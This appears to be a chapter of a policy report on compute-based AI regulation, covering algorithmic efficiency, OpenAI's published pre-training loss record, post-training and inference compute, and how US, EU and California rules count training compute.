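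## What efficiency gains do to the link between compute and capability

A developer that repeats last year's training run with this year's methods gets a better model from the same number of operations. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given number of operations buys, and it rises as researchers find better data, designs and training methods. To compare runs from different dates, analysts use *effective compute*:

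effective compute = C × G

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- G is the efficiency gain since a reference date. If the old methods would have needed three times as many operations to match the new model, G is 3.

A compute plan gives C but not G. Suppose a regulator takes today as the reference date and knows how capable a developer's current models are and how much compute went into them. The developer then files the example plan for 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, based on the measurements and industry rumours described below, range from about 2 to 10 times. The run's effective compute therefore depends on when the developer carries it out.

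| Time since the reference date | Gain of 2 times a year | Gain of 10 times a year | High figure ÷ low figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2×10²⁷ | 2.7×10²⁷ | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 1.7×10²⁷ | 8.6×10²⁷ | 5 |
| 2 years | 3.5×10²⁷ | 8.6×10²⁸ | 25 |
| 3 years | 6.9×10²⁷ | 8.6×10²⁹ | 125 |

After about eight months, the uncertainty about efficiency is larger than the threefold uncertainty about utilisation. After a year, the high figure is about five times the low one, a gap larger than a year's growth in the compute of notable training runs, which has been about fourfold. The regulator can narrow the range by moving the reference date forward whenever the developer finishes a model. If the last model was finished four months before the new run, the high figure is 1.7 times the low one.

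### How fast methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, measured the gain from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. The evaluations used two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The researchers fitted a scaling law with extra terms for the passage of time:

L = c + A × e^(−gt) ÷ P^α + B × e^(−ht) ÷ D^β

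- L is the loss, c its minimum, P the parameters and D the training tokens, as in the earlier formulas.
- t is the number of years since the reference date.
- g and h are the rates at which better methods reduce the other two terms.
- A, B, α and β are constants.

The first fraction is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data. Better methods shrink both, as if the developer had used a larger model and more text. Since training compute is about 6 × P × D, the two gains multiply. If better methods have the same effect as doubling both parameters and tokens every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months.

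Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly efficiency gain of 2.8 times, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate describes past progress, since the data end in 2023, and it covers only pre-training.

A newer experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), separates the contributions of data and model design. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent,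 so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

The example run is 86 million times larger than those experiments, and Patel and Han doubt that the results carry over fully. A small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think research on model design helped mainly by preventing failures, such as unstable training, that would have made large runs impossible, a benefit that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure.

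In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with small experiments. They removed important innovations of 2012–2023 from small models and could explain less than a tenfold efficiency gain, far below what the historical trend implies. They attributed most of the difference to the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

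In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson uses invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models to illustrate how efficiency gains can grow with scale. The design might improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that tested it in small experiments could honestly tell a regulator to expect almost no gain, then get a much stronger model from the full run.

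Even after a run, a company can calculate its efficiency gain in two ways that give different results. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3 times. It could also use the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP and find that the 2025 methods would need 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, which makes the gain 2.5 times.

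Davidson guesses that companies use the first method, and that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from it. For an intelligence explosion, in which methods would improve much faster than hardware, Davidson prefers the second method, which holds compute constant. A regulator trying to predict what a larger run will produce needs the first, because the prediction depends on the gain at the planned scale. A figure for G is of little use unless the company says at what scale it applies.

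### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the first long record of pre-training loss from a leading developer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use pre-training loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

The figures are for *log-perplexity*, or the average loss per token, and lower values are better. To calculate it, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averages the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, its log-perplexity on them is 1.0.

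OpenAI tested 13 models, as they were after pre-training, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A score of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% on the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

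Progress was very uneven. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post on the data, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss then started to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68–0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

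The factor of seven is uncertain because the faster trend line is based on less than a year of models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how analysts fit the trend.

Under standard scaling laws, if compute grows by the same factor each year, improvements in loss should shrink rather than accelerate. In the formula that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's loss, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, this steady growth reduces the part of the loss above the minimum c by the same percentage each year. If a model's loss starts 0.40 above the minimum and this gap shrinks by 10% a year, loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For the yearly fall to become several times larger, effective compute has to grow much faster than before,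 which means that training runs grew faster, methods improved faster, or both.

### More compute or better methods

The loss record alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If we assume for illustration that the exponent b is −0.1, the growth in effective compute needed for the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 depends on the minimum loss, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, which gives a rough idea of how much larger its runs could have become.

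| Assumed minimum loss | Growth in effective compute needed | Gain needed from better methods if the run was 17 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 times | 5.6 times |
| 0.3 | 17 times | None |

Under the first assumption, better methods produced a good part of the improvement, while under the second, compute alone could explain all of it. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the training compute of the 13 models. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

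In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks that both compute and methods contributed, but that the timing has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years. It fixed the problems around March 2026 and applied two years of research at once, as its president, Greg Brockman, described at the time. It also had spare compute by then, which let it train several larger models in quick succession. gw criticises METR's analysis for omitting this explanation.

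If gw is right, the rate since February reflects OpenAI catching up, and loss should fall more slowly once it has used its backlog of ideas and chips. That would be reassuring about the long-term trend but not about relying on compute plans. For two years, a regulator would have seen OpenAI's methods barely improve its pre-trained models. A plan filed in early 2026 would have looked modest by that standard, even though OpenAI already had the research that was about to make the run much more productive.

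Part of the acceleration might also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the pattern, but adds that OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

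If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and an equally good model would have an 11% higher loss, turning a score of 0.91 into 1.01. If uncorrected, a change of this size could have hidden real progress after GPT-4, making the earlier trend look too flat and the later acceleration too large. That change would not explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

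Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. Ivanov offers some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on code, web text and a mixture of other data, and the three losses correlated strongly. OpenAI's models might still behave differently.

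Anthropic's data give limited support to the idea of a wider acceleration. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the loss record Kaplan published in December also seems to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The companies used different test data, so their scores are not directly comparable.

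Two broad measures of capability show no matching acceleration in early 2026: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's own index. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. On this account, OpenAI's models were already improving during the flat years in ways that loss did not measure. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a research note, which has had less review than its reports.

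This makes it risky for a regulator to treat a sevenfold acceleration in loss as a sevenfold acceleration in capability. It also means that G has no single value, since a year's work might triple efficiency measured by loss and improve it tenfold measured by performance on some benchmark.

### Whether larger runs still produce the leading models

Defenders of compute disclosure reply that developers tend to reinvest efficiency gains. If a new method cuts the compute needed for a given model by two thirds, a company in a close race is more likely to use all of its chips to train a better model than to train last year's model with a third of the compute. The compute used in notable training runs grew fourfold each year while methods were also improving, which fits this pattern. Developers with the most compute may therefore stay at the frontier, even if a fixed number of operations keeps producing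 stronger models.

This argument works well if developers' methods are about equally efficient, because multiplying every plan by the same G doesn't change their order. But suppose company A plans 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP with methods that have improved threefold since the reference date, and company B plans 3×10²⁶ with methods that have improved tenfold. A's effective compute is 2.6×10²⁷ and B's is 3×10²⁷, so B will produce the stronger model despite planning to use less compute.

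New methods spread between companies through published papers and staff who change jobs, which probably keeps the differences smaller than that most of the time. Still, two cases show the risk of relying on rank. By Sam McCandlish's account, some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's capacity grew enormously in 2024 and 2025, yet Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI did reinvest, but mostly not in the pre-training runs that a simple compute plan would emphasise.

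Companies can also use better methods to make models cheaper to run instead of more capable. The balance of parameters and training tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute is called *Chinchilla-optimal*, after a Google DeepMind model. Patel and Han write that frontier developers train smaller models on up to 100 times more data than is Chinchilla-optimal, because smaller models cost less to run for customers and in reinforcement learning. Two companies with the same training compute and equally good methods can therefore get different losses. An outsider comparing them would mistake a choice about running costs for a difference in efficiency.

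Reinvestment thus supports using compute as a filter, provided that the cut-off is low enough to include an unusually efficient company. It helps much less with forecasting the next model, because reinvesting raises both C and G at the same time.

### Inferring efficiency and questioning outliers

Outsiders can estimate G if they know how much compute finished models used. They need a curve showing how capability rose with compute under the old methods. From that curve they read how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model, then divide by the compute the developer declared. If a model trained with 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP performs as well as the old methods would have at 2.6×10²⁷, the developer's methods have become three times as efficient.

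The regulator can apply that figure to the developer's next plan. If the next run is six months away and the threefold gain took a year, a reasonable forecast is another factor of 1.7. The forecast will be wrong if the developer makes a breakthrough, but it is based on the developer's own record instead of a range from 2 to 10.

This calculation is much more accurate with disclosed compute than without it. If an outside estimate of C is off by a factor of 30, so is the efficiency gain G. With a disclosed figure accurate to 30%, the capability curve becomes the main source of error. To draw that curve, the regulator needs several models that the developer trained with similar methods, and tests hard enough that the new model does not score nearly 100%.

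The same arithmetic can show when a model does unusually well for its declared compute, and the regulator can then ask why. The developer may have found a better method, or it may have left some of the compute out of its report. It may have trained the model on a stronger model's answers, so that part of the relevant compute is counted in another company's total. The training data may also have included the test questions, in which case the model is weaker than it looks.

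The developer described earlier declares a run on 100,000 chips but trains on all 400,000, using 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP instead of 8.6×10²⁶. If its methods have improved 2.5-fold in a year, the model will perform like one trained with the old methods on 8.6×10²⁷ FLOP. Dividing that figure by the declared compute gives an apparent efficiency gain of 10. A regulator that considered any gain from 2 to 10 plausible would have no clear reason to object. If it had records showing that other developers gained between 2 and 4 that year, it would certainly question the declaration.

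A developer could answer with its logs and a description of the new method. The regulator might also ask it to train two small models on a monitored cluster, one with the method and one without. A small difference between the models would not prove that the developer lied, because some gains grow with scale. In Davidson's example, which uses invented figures, a method that gives a 4x gain in a large run could give only 1.1x in the test. The logs would be better evidence if someone other than the developer could confirm the chip-hours.

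Such questions come too late to affect the run, but they may still deter false reports, because a company that understates its compute can't easily make the finished model perform worse in public. If the company keeps the model for its own use, the regulator would need access to run the tests.

### Reporting effective compute or loss

A developer could instead report effective compute. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities, called for new capability tests when effective compute had grown fourfold. After a threefold gain in efficiency, a training run with a third more operations would reach that threshold. If the threshold counted operations alone, tests would not be due until the company had used four times as many, by which point effective compute would have grown twelvefold.

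Only the developer knows G. A cloud provider can confirm how long a customer used 100,000 chips, but it has no record of how good the customer's methods are. Davidson's example uses gains of 3.3 and 2.5, and the company could honestly defend either. If a new run uses 1.3 times as many operations as the last one, effective compute grows 4.3-fold with the higher gain, which requires the company to test, but only 3.25-fold with the lower gain, which does not.

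As efficiency improves, outsiders can check a smaller share of the reported growth. If operations grow fourfold, provider records can confirm two doublings. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 1.6 doublings that the records can't confirm, so outsiders can check two out of 3.6. A tenfold gain adds 3.3, so they can check two out of 5.3. The regulator should therefore collect C and G separately, since a single total would not show which part it had to take on trust.

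An outside evaluator with access to the company's research could examine G, but the public might learn little from the examination, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The evidence for a large efficiency gain is often a description of the method that produced it, which a competitor would want.

Anthropic's newer policy still depends on separating compute from other causes of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the RSP that took effect in July 2026. A company crosses it when capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and when automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-sale prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. To judge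 the second condition for themselves, outsiders would need to know how quickly the company's compute had grown.

Pachocki's proposal avoids having to calculate G by basing limits on pre-training loss. Loss reflects both the operations and the methods, and a tester can measure it on the model itself. Kaplan describes the proposal as common limits that each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a better basis for limits than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the comment.

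Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, which can be a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point pace of the best open-weight models. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

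A company could also manipulate its model's loss to make the model look less capable than it is. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but can be arbitrarily capable. Subtler tricks would be harder to notice. A regulator could reduce the risk by testing on its own secret texts and measuring loss per character, so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect the result.

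Outsiders cannot measure a model's loss before the developer has trained it, so a loss figure cannot replace a compute plan. But a developer could file a predicted loss with the plan. OpenAI made such a prediction for GPT-4 shortly after training began. The regulator would compare the prediction with the measured loss when pre-training ended, often before the developer had finished post-training or released the model. If the provider's records confirmed the number of operations but the loss was far below the prediction, the developer would have to explain where the extra efficiency came from.

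## What post-training and inference compute leave out of a training plan

The example plan for 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP describes a pre-training run. After that run, the developer can make the model much more capable by using reinforcement learning, training it on data generated by other models, and letting it work longer on each problem. Some of this computation happens on chips the plan doesn't mention, and some happens after release.

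### Sources of capability outside pre-training

Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for SemiAnalysis, credit reinforcement learning with the major capability gains of late 2025. A training plan should include it, but a developer has to decide whether to count the computation used to generate the model's attempts as well as the computation used to train on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation is therefore a quarter of the computation if the developer trains on every attempt, and 77% if it trains on one in ten.

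AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move during training took 5.4×10¹³ operations, while learning from the move took about 10¹¹. They would count both. A developer that counted only the operations that change a model's parameters would have left out more than 99% of the total.

A developer can also use inference compute to produce better training data. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord suggests that a model could write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep only the best for training its successor. In mathematics and programming, software can check which answers are right. The developer may generate such data months before a run, on chips the run never uses, so a plan that lists only the run's chips and dates will leave out the compute used to generate the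 data.

*Distillation* means training a model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can be much smaller and still learn many of the stronger model's abilities. Its training plan would cover its own training but not the computation that produced the stronger model.

A model can reason longer at inference by writing out more intermediate steps, or by answering a question many times and picking the best answer. This changes no parameters, so it would not appear in a training plan. Whoever runs the model can decide how much compute to use on each question.

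The same is true of agents and teams of agents. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives the example of a hacking agent that outperforms the model it is built on. The software around the model helps it recognise vulnerabilities, and extra inference lets it scan many databases and test many exploits. Running 100 such agents at once uses about 100 times the compute of one, long after the developer has closed its training records. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that scaling up inference sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run.

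### Estimates of compute by phase

Most of the available figures are outsiders' estimates. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on examples of good answers took 3.5×10²³ FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute, which is consistent with that ratio.

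Final training runs already used only a small part of some companies' compute. Epoch AI estimates, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, used about 20% of its training compute for post-training. They thought this smaller investment had improved the model's reasoning disproportionately. Yet they also propose letting developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. R1's post-training, the phase that made the model notable, would have been close to that 20% threshold.

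When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. Such a statement can refer to chip-hours or to operations. In a March 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumed chip utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, because generating attempts uses the chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning would perform half as many operations as pre-training in the same number of chip-hours.

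Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that continuing the trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone.

Epoch AI illustrates the change with rough costs. Using the older methods, a developer might have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The new reasoning methods could give the same overall performance for $20 million and $2 million, respectively. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the data and the chips for experiments.

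A regulator who ranked models by planned training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker than GPT-4.5, but it was stronger on many useful tasks. OpenAI's total spending on research compute would have suggested a stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that this spending, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning-related post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger total training budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published a figure that would confirm or refute this.

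The 2026 evidence suggests that post-training has kept growing. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. This is a second-hand account of one specialised model, and it may not be typical of the largest developers. But a company that starts from an existing base model has no pre-training run to plan, even if it uses more compute than the original pre-training did. Epoch AI also found in March that final training runs of any kind are still a minority of research compute.

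### Three counting rules applied to one case

Suppose the developer in the worked example follows its 8.6×10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training with an equally large reinforcement-learning phase. If utilisation falls from 40% to 20%, the second phase needs 480 million chip-hours, compared with 240 million for the first. The reinforcement-learning phase then accounts for half of the operations and two thirds of the chip time.

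The developer then uses the finished model to write 20 trillion tokens, and trains a small model with 50 billion active parameters on them. The large model has 1.44 trillion active parameters, so the two steps take:

- **Writing the text:** 2 × (1.44×10¹²) × (2×10¹³) ≈ 5.8×10²⁵ FLOP
- **Training the small model:** 6 × (5×10¹⁰) × (2×10¹³) = 6×10²⁴ FLOP

Generating the training text takes almost ten times as much compute as training the small model on it, so the small model's compute total depends mainly on whether a rule includes the generation.

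In its unfinished 2024 rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and specifically included reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations applied to a training run, and the proposal did not specify whether pre-training and later reinforcement learning on the same model counted as one run or two. Each phase in the example is large enough to report by itself, but if each had used 7×10²⁵ FLOP, the developer could have called them two runs and reported neither. The proposal also did not mention synthetic data or distillation, so the developer would probably have counted only 6×10²⁴ FLOP for the small model.

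The European Commission adds up the compute for everything the developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including work after release. The large model's total is therefore 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP. The developer reports this as one number to two significant figures, so the Commission might not learn how much of it was reinforcement learning. The developer may leave out the compute for training *reward models*, separate models that score the attempts.

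For the small model, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the stronger parent model but includes the compute used to generate any synthetic data that is not public. That gives 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the developer discarded three quarters of the synthetic data and so had to generate four times as much, the count would be 2.4×10²⁶. If the developer published the synthetic data, the count would fall to 6×10²⁴, below the threshold, although the small model would be the same.

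California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This avoids the American proposal's uncertainty about separate runs. The definition does not mention synthetic data, so the small model's count is probably 6×10²⁴ FLOP.

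| Rule | Large model, in FLOP | Small distilled model, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | 1.7×10²⁷, or two runs of 8.6×10²⁶ | Probably 6×10²⁴ |
| EU guidelines | 1.7×10²⁷ | 6.4×10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | 1.7×10²⁷ | Probably 6×10²⁴ |

None of the three rules counts any of the 1.7×10²⁷ FLOP used to train the large model toward the small one, although the small model learned from the large one. Counting all of it would also be misleading, since a developer that distilled ten small models would count the same training ten times. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of a stronger model's training compute passes into the data it generates. A simple alternative would be to require the plan for a distilled model to name its parent, so that the regulator could look up the parent's figures.

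The EU and California rules also differ when another company modifies the large model. The Commission normally treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could use 5×10²⁶ FLOP for further reinforcement learning, fifty times the EU's threshold for new models, without taking on a provider's duties. California's law would probably cover that company, because it would have used more than 10²⁶ operations itself.

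The Commission chose a relative limit because changing a large model takes more compute than changing a small one. That makes sense for a fixed amount of extra data, but a modest amount of reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal. If 20% of DeepSeek-R1's training compute went to post-training, post-training used a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Another company doing the same work on DeepSeek's base model would then have stayed under the limit of one third.

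If the modifying company does not know the original compute figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model above the EU threshold falls to a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/170 of the limit in the example. A company that modifies other developers' models therefore has a reason to want those developers to publish their compute figures.

### Training without a starting date

A training plan assumes that managers decide at some point to start a run. Large-scale post-training already shortens the period before that decision. The developer has an architecture and a working model and may need fewer scaling experiments, so it can begin an expensive phase soon after somebody proposes it.

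A developer that trains a model continuously may never make a separate decision to start a large run. Suppose it keeps 20,000 GB200 chips updating one model at 40% utilisation. They perform about 1.7×10²⁴ operations a day, or 5.2×10²⁵ in a month and 6.3×10²⁶ in a year. If the developer treated each month's update as a separate run, none would have reached the threshold in Commerce's proposal.

This model would pass the EU's cumulative threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within six days. The Commission would receive a notice in the first weeks, but the threshold would not trigger another as the total grew sixtyfold over the year. The developer would have to keep its technical documentation up to date, but the Commission would have to know when to ask for it.

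Ord describes an even faster process, based on AlphaGo Zero. The program used a long search to find better moves than its neural network could choose alone, then trained the network to predict those moves. The improved network made the next search stronger. Ord calculates that AlphaGo Zero presumably went through 1,960 rounds of this in 40 days, about one every half hour. By the end, the network played at roughly the level of a human professional without any search.

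A language model might improve in the same way if its developer repeatedly trained it to immediately give the answers it had previously reached through long reasoning. Ord cautions that this may not work, because progress could stop early or each round could take too long. If it did work, a company could greatly improve its best model without outsiders noticing, since the EU's rules require oversight only when the company deploys the model. Ord therefore thinks it would be very valuable for companies to disclose current capabilities and immediate plans for greater ones.

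For such cases, Erben and colleagues propose that the trigger be the commitment to a training programme expected to pass the threshold within a set period. In the example, managers would make that commitment when they assign the 20,000 chips to the work. The decision leaves a record, and the regulator can compare the number of chips with the developer's contracts.

The length of the forward-looking period can determine whether a programme is covered. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the example programme takes 58 days to qualify, so a 90-day period would cover it but a 30-day period would not. A regulator would also need to know about growth after the first notice. It could require a new notice every six months, giving the operations performed so far and the number expected in the next six months, or whenever the developer assigned substantially more chips to the programme.

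### Whether total capacity fills the gap

Ord's main challenge to compute-based rules concerns inference after release. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pre-training compute. By this rule, using 10,000 times more inference would make the small distilled model, trained with 6×10²⁴ FLOP, perform like one trained with 3.8×10²⁷ FLOP, which is more than twice the compute used to train its parent.

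The result is only a rough guide. In the studies that Ord cites, a tenfold increase in inference is worth between half and all of a tenfold increase in pre-training, which would give between 6×10²⁶ and 6×10²⁸ FLOP. The benefit is greatest for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more inference does not help, but developers have been raising it. OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

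A regulator could set a lower training threshold for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. Ord mentions this option but thinks it would make the rules more complicated and the boundaries less clear. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be harder still, because the same model would fall above or below it depending on how people used it.

Defenders of compute disclosure can reply that inference also runs on chips, which outsiders can count. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, which limits the total compute it can use for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference, however it divides them. A regulator can still learn something from that total when the size of a single run is no longer very informative.

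The reply is strongest on how widely a company can use a new model. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times more inference to do a task, its developer can immediately apply it to only 1% as many tasks. Suppose an ordinary answer from the small model is 1,000 tokens long and a GB200 runs at 10% utilisation. With 10,000 times more inference, each answer would take one chip about 67 minutes. A company with 100,000 chips could produce about 2.2 million such answers a day, compared with 22 billion ordinary ones. A government worried about AI replacing a large part of the workforce would want to know that limit.

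The reply is much weaker where a few answers could do serious harm. At the same rate, 100 chips could work through 100 difficult questions in just over an hour, and records of national or company capacity would not show it. The developer need not own the chips either, because anyone can rent hardware and run a model whose parameters are public. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that malicious users may turn to such models as inference brings the models' performance closer to the frontier.

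Inference is also easier than training to spread across sites, so a government that watches only the largest data centres would miss more of it. The amount of work a given number of chips can do also keeps changing. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Someone who counted only computing capacity would have underestimated the growth in potential agent work by a factor of almost 1.8. In a reply to Ord about the cost of inference, Epoch AI also notes that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly. A capacity figure therefore needs regular updates on efficiency, as a training figure does.

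A more basic problem is that the same chips can serve customers or do research. Dean and Larsen use one category of a company's logs for both generating reinforcement learning attempts and running the company's internal coding assistants. Some customer conversations also become training data, so a single job can both serve a customer and help improve the next model.

A developer can switch chips between these uses quickly. Suppose it serves customers with 300,000 GB200s, which are busy for 16 hours a day. If it uses them for reinforcement learning during the other eight, it gains 240 million chip-hours in 100 days, as many as the pre-training run in the example used. At 20% utilisation, that is 4.3×10²⁶ FLOP. The sites would not need especially fast connections between them, because each group of chips could generate its attempts separately and send the results to a central training cluster.

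The developer's contracts and chip count would not change. A regulator could learn of the extra research from an audited report on how the company divides its compute, if the report recorded which inference fed into training.
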